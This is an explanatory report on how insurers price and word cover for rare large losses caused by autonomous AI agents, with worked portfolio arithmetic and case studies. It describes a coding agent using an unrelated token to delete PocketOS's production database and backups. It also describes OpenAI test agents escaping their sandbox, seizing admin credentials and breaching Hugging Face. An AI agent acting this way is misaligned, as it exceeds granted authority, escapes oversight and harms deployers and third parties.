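# Insuring and pricing tail risks from autonomous AI agents

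## How insurance pays for rare large losses

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and acts on real systems with limited or no human review, for example by placing orders, moving money or changing software. Most agent failures cost little, but a few could cost more than all the others combined. Insurers use the term tail risk for the chance of a rare loss that is very large compared with ordinary losses. Insurance has long paid for such losses in shipping, aviation and nuclear power, and some insurers now sell cover for AI agents. Whether their methods suit the worst agent failures depends on a few assumptions behind those methods.

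An agent can do damage before anyone can step in. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an unrelated access token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, in nine seconds. The latest backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could then recover was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with a machine-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently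 in full. The remaining losses were from the outage and the disruption to customers.

Who pays depends on contracts, on law and on who holds which policy. PocketOS was the deployer, the firm that uses an AI agent in its own operations. Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, was the agent developer. Cursor was running on a model from Anthropic, which was the model provider, a company whose general-purpose AI model many developers use to build agents. The car-rental firms were injured third parties. Any of these parties may have an insurer, which takes a premium and promises to pay for defined losses, and the insurer may have a reinsurer, which sells insurance to insurers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect deployers, agent developers and model providers all to need cover. The lead author works for a company that sells such cover and so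 has an interest in the forecast.

### Damage to oneself and liability to others

First-party insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation. PocketOS's outage is a loss of this kind. Liability insurance pays compensation that the policyholder owes to someone else, and typically the cost of legal defence. If a rental firm lost bookings and sued PocketOS, that would be a liability claim. The firm might instead claim on its own policy, if it covers interruptions that begin at a supplier.

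A victim's cyber policy and an operator's liability policy depend on different facts. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI had developed escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, uses that attack as its example. The victim's cyber policy typically covers unauthorised access, whether by a person or an AI agent. The operator's liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the operator. A claimant would therefore probably have to show not only that the agent went astray, but also that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, contain it or respond to it.

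American law provides several grounds for such a claim. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) list negligence, liability for defective products, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions, which courts could extend to AI agents. They expect developers and providers to carry most of the liability when a system falls short of its task or pursues goals that conflict with the user's. Users would be liable for misuse and for deploying a system unreasonably far beyond limits they knew or should have known. Courts have not settled much of this. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), based on interviews with eight executives as well as analysts, reports that companies are still working out who is liable for an agent's actions. This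 creates a practical difficulty for insurers, because the same outage may fall under a different policy depending on which legal argument succeeds.

### Pooling

As an illustration, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that deploy AI agents. Each firm has a 2 per cent chance per year of an agent failure, each failure costs $500,000, and a failure at one firm doesn't change the chance of a failure at another.

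A firm with a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000 has an expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, of 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 per year. In any given year it loses either nothing or $500,000. The standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average, is $500,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = $70,000. This is seven times the expected loss, which is too much variation for a firm to budget for on its own.

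The insurer can. Expected losses simply add up, so 1,000 firms have an expected loss of $10m, or 20 failures a year. Standard deviations do not add up in this way. When losses are independent it is their squares, the variances, that add, and the standard deviation of the total is therefore $70,000 × √1,000, about $2.2m. For n policies, each with expected loss μ and standard deviation σ, the spread relative to the expected loss is

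σ√n ÷ nμ = (σ ÷ μ) ÷ √n.

By the law of large numbers, the average loss per policy tends towards the expected loss as the number of policies grows. With a hundred times as many policies, the relative spread is one tenth as large. Here is the effect in the illustrative portfolio.

| Policies | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected loss | Loss exceeded about once in 200 years | The same, per policy |
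|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1m | $0.7m | 70% | $3m | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | $10m | $2.2m | 22% | $16m | $16,000 |
| 10,000 | $100m | $7m | 7% | about $119m | about $11,900 |

The spread in dollars still grows, from $0.7m to $7m, but each policyholder needs to contribute less, beyond its own expected loss, for the insurer to survive a bad year. That extra contribution falls from $20,000 in the smallest pool to $6,000 in the middle one and less than $2,000 in the largest, and this saving is most of what insurers offer their customers.

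### Dividing the loss

Policies rarely pay a loss in full. The deductible is the part of each covered loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Its effect depends on what counts as one loss, which can be hard to determine for agents. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions might count as one event or many. Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong payments of $25,000 each under a policy with a $25,000 deductible. The insurer owes $475,000 if the payments count as one event, but nothing if they count as 20.

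A policy's limit is the most it pays. Policies often have one limit for each claim and another for the whole year, and may also set a lower limit, called a sublimit, for one type of loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article by a company co-founder, warns that a firm with $5m of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim. In the base form of the illustrative portfolio, each policy has no deductible and a limit of $500,000, just enough to pay for a failure in full.

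A layer is a slice of loss between a lower and an upper amount, covered by one party. If a loss comes to X, whoever covers the layer from a to b pays

min(max(X − a, 0), b − a).

Insurers share losses with reinsurers in layers. Suppose a reinsurer covers the illustrative portfolio's yearly losses between $15m and $25m. In a year with 32 failures, which cost $16m, the insurer pays $15m and the reinsurer pays $1m. In a year with 60 failures, which cost $30m, the reinsurer pays its full $10m and the insurer pays the other $20m, including the $5m above the layer. Independent failures at a rate of 2 per cent would practically never produce 60 in a year. An insurer that buys cover for such a year must think that the failures may not be independent or that the 2 per cent rate may be wrong.

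### Measuring the tail and charging for it

Two measures describe the size of losses in a bad year. Value at risk is the level that the insurer's annual losses have only a small, stated probability of exceeding. For the illustrative 1,000 policies, value at risk at 0.5 per cent a year is the $16m in the table. Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average loss in a stated percentage of the worst years, and for the worst 0.5 per cent it is about $17m. The two figures are close because the losses are independent and equal in size, so the probability of larger total losses falls quickly beyond $16m.

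Value at risk and expected shortfall diverge when one very large loss is possible. If the illustration includes a further loss of $200m, from whatever cause, with a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the expected loss rises by only $200,000. Value at risk at 0.5 per cent rises only slightly, to about $16.5m, because the new loss is rarer than the threshold, but expected shortfall jumps to about $56m. An insurer that looked only at value at risk would see almost no change, even though the new loss could bankrupt it.

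Losses are heavy-tailed when their probability falls so slowly with size that a few events make up much of the total. If the tail is heavy enough, pooling stops working. Trout and colleagues explain that one loss can then dwarf everything else the insurer covers, so each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to pay for one. They argue that agent losses could become heavy-tailed if insurers and developers make little effort to control the largest ones. This is a warning about how the market may develop, as nobody has yet fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to a long record of agent claims.

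A premium has three main parts. The expected loss is the largest in an ordinary line of business, and in the illustration it is $10,000 per policy. Expenses cover staff, commissions and claims handling. The cost of capital is the return that investors require for money held in case of a bad year. An insurer that collected exactly $10m for losses and held nothing else would run short in more than four years out of ten. To pay every claim in all but one year in 200, it would need another $6m of capital. According to Trout and colleagues, the minimum capital that regulators require typically corresponds to a 1-in-200 one-year loss.

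Policyholders' behaviour can make these calculations wrong. Adverse selection occurs when riskier firms buy cover at an average price while careful firms stay away because they would be overpaying. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For instance, an insured firm might leave an agent with wider permissions than its task requires.

### When a risk is insurable

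In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out eight criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues condense these to six and apply them to AI. In their scoring, an ordinary hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) meets all six, while a fault in a model that many firms use scores much worse.

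| Condition | Meaning | Shared-model failure, as scored by Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nobody chooses when the loss happens | Met |
| Assessable probability and size | The insurer can estimate how often and how much | Partly met: providers publish accounts of their outages, but such events are few |
| Independence | One firm's loss does not come with another's | Fails: every firm that uses the model meets the fault at the same time |
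| Bounded maximum | The insurer can put a ceiling on the worst case | Fails: the worst case grows with the number of firms that use the model |
| Affordable premium | Some price suits both buyer and insurer | Fails: a price that covered the worst case would exceed what firms would pay |
| No intentional loss | The policyholder neither causes the loss on purpose nor grows careless because of the cover | Largely met: customers do not control the provider |

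These scores are informed judgements. Leung and colleagues worked from public descriptions of insurance products and had no claims data, because no insurer that sells AI cover has published its loss record in enough detail. Still, the illustrative portfolio's arithmetic supports most of the scores and shows that tail risks strain four of the six conditions, even leaving aside what caused a loss.

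Independence is the most important assumption because the $2.2m standard deviation depends entirely on it. A fault that hits many firms together makes their losses no longer independent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry can absorb one loss of $400m, but not 10,000 claims that all follow from one AI provider's error.

It is a little too strong to say that the bounded-maximum condition fails for the insurer, because policy limits always cap what it pays. With 1,000 policies limited to $500,000 each, the illustrative insurer can never owe more than $500m. But that is 50 times the expected loss and about 31 times the 1-in-200 loss, so the cap offers little reassurance unless failures are independent. The cap doesn't help the firms either, because any damage above a policy's limit stays with the policyholder or the people it harmed.

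Rare large losses push up premiums because insurers must pay for capital whether or not the losses occur. The extra $200m loss adds $200 per policy to the expected loss, which any of the firms could afford. But to survive that loss, an insurer would need roughly $200m of additional capital, or would have to pay a reinsurer to provide it, and then recover a return on that sum from its 1,000 customers every year.

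Pooling also does not correct a wrong estimate of the chance of failure. If the true chance is 3 per cent and the insurer believes it is 2, the expected loss is $15m, and losses reach or exceed $16m in more than one year in three, instead of the one year in 200 that the insurer expects. Selling more policies increases the shortfall in dollars. For common failures, the insurer would soon notice the error because it would see 30 claims instead of 20, provided that the rate stays stable long enough to measure. Errors about very rare losses are much harder to detect. If the yearly chance of a loss is one in 1,000, an insurer has a 98 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 years. If the chance were twice as high, it would still have a 96 per cent chance of seeing none. Claims Journal reports that insurers have little claims history of any kind for losses that AI causes.

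Leung and colleagues regard the remaining two conditions, chance and intent, as satisfied or nearly so. Their reasoning on intent holds for the fault itself, since a deployer does not cause its provider's outage. It holds less well for the damage, because a deployer chooses how heavily to depend on one provider, and their own list of remedies includes a working second supplier. Agents complicate the question of intent further, because many policies exclude harm that the insured party causes intentionally, and an agent may carry out what looks like a deliberate attack that its operator neither authorised nor expected. A policyholder would naturally argue, as Stewarts frames it, that intent is a state of a human mind, so an agent's conduct cannot count as intentional. It is not yet clear whether insurers will try to attribute an agent's acts to the company that runs it, or how courts would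 respond.

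## Defining which agent failures a policy covers

How many agent failures an insurer pays for depends on how the policy defines them. In the illustrative portfolio, 1,000 firms have a total of 20 failures a year, each costing $500,000. Suppose that in eight of these an outsider breaks in and misuses the agent, and in the other twelve the agent itself does the damage, using access the firm gave it. A policy that pays only after a break-in has an expected loss of $4m a year across the portfolio. If it also pays for the agent's own mistakes, the expected loss is $10m. An insurer therefore has to settle the wording before it can count claims or set a premium.

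### Trigger and cause

The trigger is the event that must happen before a policy pays. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as an attack that takes a server down. A Reuters report in Carrier Management describes a loss that may not qualify. A company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company suffers a loss, but there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset.

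An insurer can instead base the trigger on the agent's behaviour. Cowbell, an American insurer, will sell a policy of this kind to small and medium-sized firms from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate or unsafe output or failing to stay within established controls. None of these requires an intruder, but a firm that never wrote down what its agent was allowed to do may struggle to prove that the agent exceeded its scope. An agent acting as designed can also make a decision that loses a great deal of money, and Carrier Management reports that some insurers may treat such a decision as outside cyber cover.

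The contract must then say how closely the trigger has to be connected to the loss. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* explains that some exclusions remove claims "for" a particular loss, while others remove claims "arising out of" AI output, which can include losses with only an incidental connection to AI. Policy forms also lack a standard definition of AI. One refers to systems that pursue objectives set by humans, and another to systems with varying degrees of autonomy that may adapt after deployment.

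Many agent losses have several causes. If a criminal hides an instruction in an email and an agent then pays a false invoice, the firm could describe its loss as fraud, a security failure or an AI error. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, gives simpler examples from an actuary's point of view. An agent that leaks its login details causes a cyber loss, and one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person causes an errors and omissions loss (E&O, the liability cover for mistakes in professional work). When two agents sharing a task exchange details of their owners' clients, Li classifies the loss as both cyber and E&O.

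### Whose loss, and what the policy takes away

A policy also has to name the people and systems it covers. Cowbell's policy covers claims by others and the firm's own costs, including the investigation, money it cannot recover and charges that an agent runs up in an uncontrolled loop. Some AI policies cover a model only if the policyholder has declared and listed it, and only when it is used for its declared purpose. A firm could therefore lose cover if its supplier replaces the model mid-year or its staff use an existing agent for a new purpose.

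Exclusions then remove losses that would otherwise qualify. Bloomberg Law mentions policies that exclude "black-box" systems, meaning systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, such an exclusion could leave very little coverage for AI agents, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output. The Bloomberg Law article argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI. Exclusions for professional services, data or contractual liability can bar a claim over an agent's failure just as fully, and are easier to overlook.

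### One event or many

The aggregation clause determines when several losses count as one event. Under the deductible in the earlier example, the policyholder wanted 20 wrong payments to count as a single event. A per-event limit can reverse that preference. Suppose a policy pays up to $500,000 per event and $1m per year, with no deductible, and one badly set permission leads an agent to cause three losses of $400,000. The insurer owes $500,000 if the losses count as one event and $1m if they count as three, because their $1.2m total exceeds the yearly limit.

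If a policy combines all losses "arising from one cause", an agent's losses will usually count as a single event, because someone can nearly always trace its actions back to one instruction, permission or fault. If the policy counts each act separately, there could be thousands of events. Either rule can favour the insurer or the policyholder, depending on the loss, so both have reason to agree on one before a loss occurs.

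### PocketOS: a loss without an intruder

The PocketOS deletion shows that coverage can depend on how a policy words its trigger. The agent used a valid access token to delete the database, and Infosecurity Magazine warns that a cyber policy may have no trigger when a firm's own agent destroys records in this way. PocketOS could argue that the token was unrelated to the task, so the agent had no authority to use it. An insurer could reply that the agent and the token both belonged to PocketOS's own operations, and that nobody had broken in. The dispute would be over whether "unauthorised" describes the credential or how it is used. PocketOS would have a stronger claim under a policy that also covers "system failure", if the policy's definition of that term fits what happened.

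Cowbell's trigger would fit the facts better, because the agent plausibly exceeded its authorised scope. But meeting the trigger would not by itself determine what the insurer owed. Most of the remaining loss came from the outage, and Insurance Journal mentions the cost of restoring operations but does not list lost income among its examples of cover. Those examples are not exhaustive, so the firm would have to check the contract.

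Claims from the car-rental firms would fit best under technology E&O, which covers a software company's failures towards its customers. Leung and colleagues note that these policies often exclude or under-insure AI that a firm built itself, but PocketOS was using another company's coding agent. General liability insurance would probably pay little, because it mainly covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and standard American forms do not count electronic data as tangible.

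### Hugging Face: the victim and the operator

The attack on Hugging Face involved unauthorised access, but the operator's cover depends partly on what its staff knew beforehand. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it was testing agents' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve the test, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes these actions as unintended.

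Hugging Face's position is simpler. Based on typical policies, Stewarts expects a victim's cyber insurance to pay for incident response and data restoration, and possibly for lost income and third-party claims. Cyber insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would remove this cover. Hugging Face's claim might well be small, because it contained the breach and Reuters found no reported damage from the recent escapes by AI agents.

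OpenAI's cover is harder to predict. Its own cyber policy would not automatically pay for an attack on someone else. Stewarts thinks a "system failure" clause might help, but less easily if the agents acted outside the operator's systems. Its E&O cover requires a wrongful act to be shown, so events in the weeks before the attack matter. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took that server offline, made changes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

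OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A claimant would use this history to argue that OpenAI had not taken reasonable precautions. The same history could help OpenAI with its insurer, because E&O insurance covers carelessness. That would change if the insurer could show that someone expected the break-in and let the test run anyway, because the harm might then count as intentional. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board at the time.

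Hugging Face might also sue OpenAI as a stranger rather than as a customer. Stewarts suggests that general liability insurance could then apply, depending on the legal grounds of the claim. American insurers have been adding AI exclusions to this type of policy.

OpenAI was a victim too, because its agents broke into its own research infrastructure and knocked out the software server on 4 July. That part of the loss resembles PocketOS's, except that the agents exploited a flaw to obtain administrator credentials OpenAI had never given them. This difference favours cover because it makes the agents' actions much easier to describe as "unauthorised access".

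It is also unclear how many events occurred. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate test environments over 7–13 July. OpenAI (2026), in updates to its first public statement, reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. An insurer might count all this as one event with a single cause, the faulty isolation of the test. It might instead treat the compromise that OpenAI ended on 5 July and the one that began on 8 July as separate events, because the agents used a different flaw the second time. Or it might count one event for each company the agents entered. The period of 7–13 July doesn't determine the number of events,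 because OpenAI chose those dates to define the scope of the investigation, and they don't come from an insurance contract.

Insurers may also struggle to get enough evidence about a failure. Wijk and his co-authors spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they state that no redaction removed information important to their conclusions except where noted. An insurer settling a large claim would probably want more time and its own copy of the records. Li writes that in smaller incidents, too, a thin audit trail and unpredictable behaviour make it hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

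### Silent coverage and the lesson of NotPetya

Much of this uncertainty comes from policies that insurers wrote without agents in mind. Silent coverage is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither names nor excludes them, while affirmative coverage names the AI losses it pays for. With silent coverage, an insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. If the illustrative insurer set its premiums for eight break-ins a year, and a court then ruled that its policy also covered the other twelve failures, its expected loss would rise from $4m to $10m without any extra premium.

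Insurers have failed to specify whether policies cover a new risk before. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world, and some of them claimed on property policies that said little or nothing about cyberattacks. When the drug maker Merck claimed, its insurers cited an exclusion for war and refused to pay, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Insurers came to call the problem "silent cyber". According to Leung and colleagues, Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, responded with bulletins requiring property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses.

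Silent cyber is a useful but imperfect comparison. The usual question there was whether a non-cyber policy covered damage that began with a cyberattack. Leung and colleagues point out that with AI, the parties may first disagree about whether it caused the loss, served as a tool, was the product that failed or was merely present. The clause "AI losses are covered" would not settle that disagreement. Another difference is that firms could already buy separate cyber insurance when the drafters of standard American policies dealt with cyber risk, as Rosanes (2026) observes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

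The insurance broker Aon estimates that silent coverage accounts for more than 90 per cent of the AI risks that insurers cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The article does not give Aon's method, so the figure is best taken as a broker's impression that most AI cover is accidental.

### A map of what insurers claim to cover

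Leung and colleagues tried to chart the market in more detail by comparing 55 threats, from hallucination to rogue agents, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements (amendments attached to a policy) that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using AI models to help find sources and check consistency. The coders discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still disagreed.

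| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat or describes it broadly enough to include it | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | The product neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | The product or endorsement expressly removes it | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position | Irrelevant to the product, or too little public evidence | 969 | – |

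The 52.7 per cent figure is easy to misread because it, too, is based on public descriptions rather than the contracts customers sign. A product page that mentioned "hallucination" was enough for an affirmative code, so Leung and colleagues treat their total as an upper bound. More than half of the 26 items were included because they offer AI cover, which makes a high affirmative share unsurprising. The count also gives a new product with few customers the same weight as the whole market for standard cyber insurance. None of this conflicts with Aon's 90 per cent, which is about how much risk falls under each kind of policy.

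For "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without permission, the study found several exclusions and no affirmative cover. It found neither exclusions nor affirmative cover for agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, even though this combination lets attackers steal data by planting instructions. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) had seven codes for affirmative cover and no recorded incident, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three codes. This mismatch suggests that insurers have so far chosen what to cover for reasons other than frequency, although public incidents are not the same as insurance claims.

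### Exclusions and products on the market

The most widely used American exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms. When added to a general liability policy, its form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to products and completed work. Rosanes reports that the agency Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

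These records do not show how many customers have lost cover. An insurer may file a form and never attach it to a policy, and an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. The effect on cover for agents is also uncertain, because the forms name generative AI and, like the policies they amend, deal mostly with physical and advertising injury. CG 40 47 would have removed little of PocketOS's cover, but it could matter a great deal to a firm whose agent controls machinery. Verisk is considering a further optional exclusion for AI agents.

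Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, including E&O and the directors' and officers' insurance that protects executives. Leung and colleagues judged that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats. They judged that the Verisk forms exclude only three, but warned that a literal reading of "arising out of" could make those forms exclude many more.

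Cyber insurers have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Carrier Management reports that they are generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, and QBE says its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident that begins with AI. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for failures at a shared model provider.

Meanwhile a small group of companies sells affirmative cover. The codes in this table again reflect public descriptions.

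| Seller | Main subject of the cover | Threats coded affirmative, of 55 | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performing worse than its seller guaranteed | 12 | 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | 30 | April 2025 |
| AIUC | Liability for agent failures, linked to an audit | 44 | July 2025 |
| Coalition | AI events within a cyber policy | 41 | 2025 |
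| Testudo | AI liability for medium-sized firms | 22 | January 2026 |
| Cowbell | Agent failures at small and medium-sized firms | Not in the study | January 2027 |

A policy can describe the failures it covers broadly and still pay only a limited amount. Armilla's limit is $25m, and AIUC and Munich Re each offer up to $50m. Those sums would easily cover an accident like PocketOS's, but they are small compared with the exposure of the largest AI developers. Testudo's chief executive says some of those developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

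Sublimits can shrink the cover of smaller firms too. Suppose the illustrative insurer covers all 20 failures but pays at most $100,000 for each of the twelve without an intruder. Its expected loss is then $5.2m. The policies still have a $500,000 headline limit and explicitly cover agent failures, but the firms bear the other $4.8m of the $10m expected loss.

### Whether insurers should exclude AI

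The case for exclusions is that they stop insurers from covering risks they have not priced. An insurer that cannot estimate a loss should not accidentally promise to pay for it, especially with capital that backs other customers' claims. An explicit exclusion also lets a firm see the gap in its cover and gives specialist insurers a reason to fill it. Leung and colleagues consider many of the excluded threats insurable, and see the exclusions as particular insurers' decisions about where the risk should be covered.

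The main objection is that standard policies are losing cover before other products replace it. Rosanes wrote in August that no "admitted" product replaced the cover that the standard forms remove. Admitted insurers are licensed by a state, and a state guaranty fund will generally pay at least part of their claims if they fail. Cowbell's policy does not change this, since *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company will sell it on a non-admitted basis. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many firms have lost AI cover without noticing, though her company has an interest in the problem because it aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk.

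Marsh, the largest insurance broker, calls exclusions a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. It also warns that exclusions will lead to more disputes. Marsh acts for buyers, so its position is predictable, but the warning is sound where the wording is broad. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. Under CG 40 47, a later injury claim could be excluded if that estimate contributed to the injury. A broad exclusion still leaves the insurer uncertain, because the dispute shifts from whether the policy covers AI to whether AI played a part in the loss, and AI will soon play some part in most ordinary work.

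A narrower exclusion, with the option to buy the cover back, would answer much of this objection. Zhu (2026) proposes something similar in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, with wording that states which AI losses are covered, a separate overall limit for those losses, and a rule agreed in advance for dividing losses with mixed causes. In the illustrative portfolio, the basic policy would cover break-ins, with an expected loss of $4,000 per firm, and an optional extension would cover the agent's own mistakes, with an expected loss of another $6,000. The $6,000 figure holds only if all 1,000 firms buy the extension. Firms with loosely supervised agents would be the most eager to buy it, so an insurer that based everyone's price on $6,000 would probably lose money.

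## Estimating how often an agent fails

The illustrative insurer assumes that each firm has a 2 per cent chance of an agent failure per year. A real insurer has to estimate this figure from very few past claims. It also has to decide what to count, because a rate per firm can become badly wrong within months if the firms give their agents more to do.

### The unit of exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced them. A car insurer can measure exposure in cars or miles driven. For AI agents, an insurer could use firms, tasks, tool calls (an agent's requests to other software, such as to delete a file) or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Suppose each firm's agent completes 1,000 tasks a day, and an average task takes 20 tool calls and 50,000 tokens.

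| Unit | Units per firm per year | Rate equivalent to 2% per firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| Task | 365,000 | 1 in 18 million |
| Tool call | 7.3 million | 1 in 365 million |
| Token | 18 billion | about 1 in 900 billion |

All four rates describe the same risk until usage changes. If a firm triples its agent's work to 3,000 tasks a day and the rate per task stays the same, its expected loss rises from $10,000 to about $30,000 a year, but an insurer that charges per firm collects no extra premium. Charging per token creates a different problem. Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can use vastly more tokens for a marginal improvement in results. The failure rate per token then falls even if customers see just as many failures.

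Insurers usually estimate exposure from a firm's revenue or size. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure AI usage directly, for example by the number of calls to a provider's model, which the provider could report automatically. They cite anecdotal evidence from partners of the lead author's company that usage tends to jump when a firm moves from a pilot to full production. A firm could easily make that move halfway through a policy year.

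Counting calls alone treats them all as equally dangerous, but an agent that can only read files cannot delete a database. Zhu argues that insurers should rate an agent's autonomy directly, by asking what authority the firm has delegated to it and which actions need approval. The same model may pose little risk as a drafting tool but a lot inside a payment system. A sensible measure would probably count only actions that can cause a covered loss, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but no insurer has published rates on that basis.

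### Incidents and usage since 2023

The standard measure of road safety is deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for AI from public data. Their incident index averages four series: public incident reports, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic that combines figures such as content reports and banned accounts. Their usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and firms' spending on AI models. It counts spending twice to give business use more weight.

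With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.8 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.3. Incidents grew by roughly 100 per cent a year and usage by roughly 350 per cent, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. The fall doesn't depend on any one series. When Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn, and then each pair, incidents per unit of usage still fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, the only incident figures left came from companies, and those contain hardly any data for 2023.

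The size of the fall is much less certain. In the only comparison that takes both figures from the same company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by only about an eighth. Trout and colleagues also suspect that under-reporting of public incidents has grown, which would make the fall look steeper than it was. They argue that the company figures overcount harm because they include harm that the companies prevented. But each series is measured relative to its own 2023 value, so an overcount affects the trend only if it grows faster than the harm itself.

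Trout and colleagues draw only a directional conclusion and list further reasons for caution. They have three annual data points. Their incidents mix actual harm, thwarted misuse and unproven legal claims, and most of their usage data come from consumers rather than firms that run agents. Firms also have good reason not to disclose their own failures.

The most useful lesson for an insurer may be that claims can rise even when each task becomes safer. Suppose agents in the illustrative portfolio followed the index for one year, with 4.5 times as much work and twice as many failures. Each task would be less than half as likely to fail, but the insurer would pay for 40 failures instead of 20, and its expected loss would rise from $10m to $20m. The index can't be used to estimate the 2 per cent rate, because it sets every series to 1 at the start and so contains no absolute rates.

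### Testing instead of waiting for claims

Insurers can estimate the absolute rate from claims, but only slowly. If the 1,000 illustrative firms have 20 failures in their first year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, so the expected loss could be between $6m and $15m. More years of claims would narrow the interval if nothing else changed. But the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, and Trout and colleagues conclude that tables built from past claims will keep lagging behind the agents insurers are asked to cover.

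They propose filling the gap with performance evaluations, in which testers run a firm's own agent on realistic tasks and count the failures. Unlike industry-wide claims data, these evaluations measure the current version of the agent and capture differences between agents built on the same model, which may fail at very different rates because of their permissions and safeguards. Zhu is more cautious about the evaluations that AI developers publish. He argues that they show insurers how losses could occur but are not a record of losses. He adds that cyber insurers also relied on scenarios and exposure estimates before they had long claims histories.

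How much can a clean test prove? Suppose an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, and its true chance of failure per task is p. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at the 95 per cent level, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

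p ≈ 3/n.

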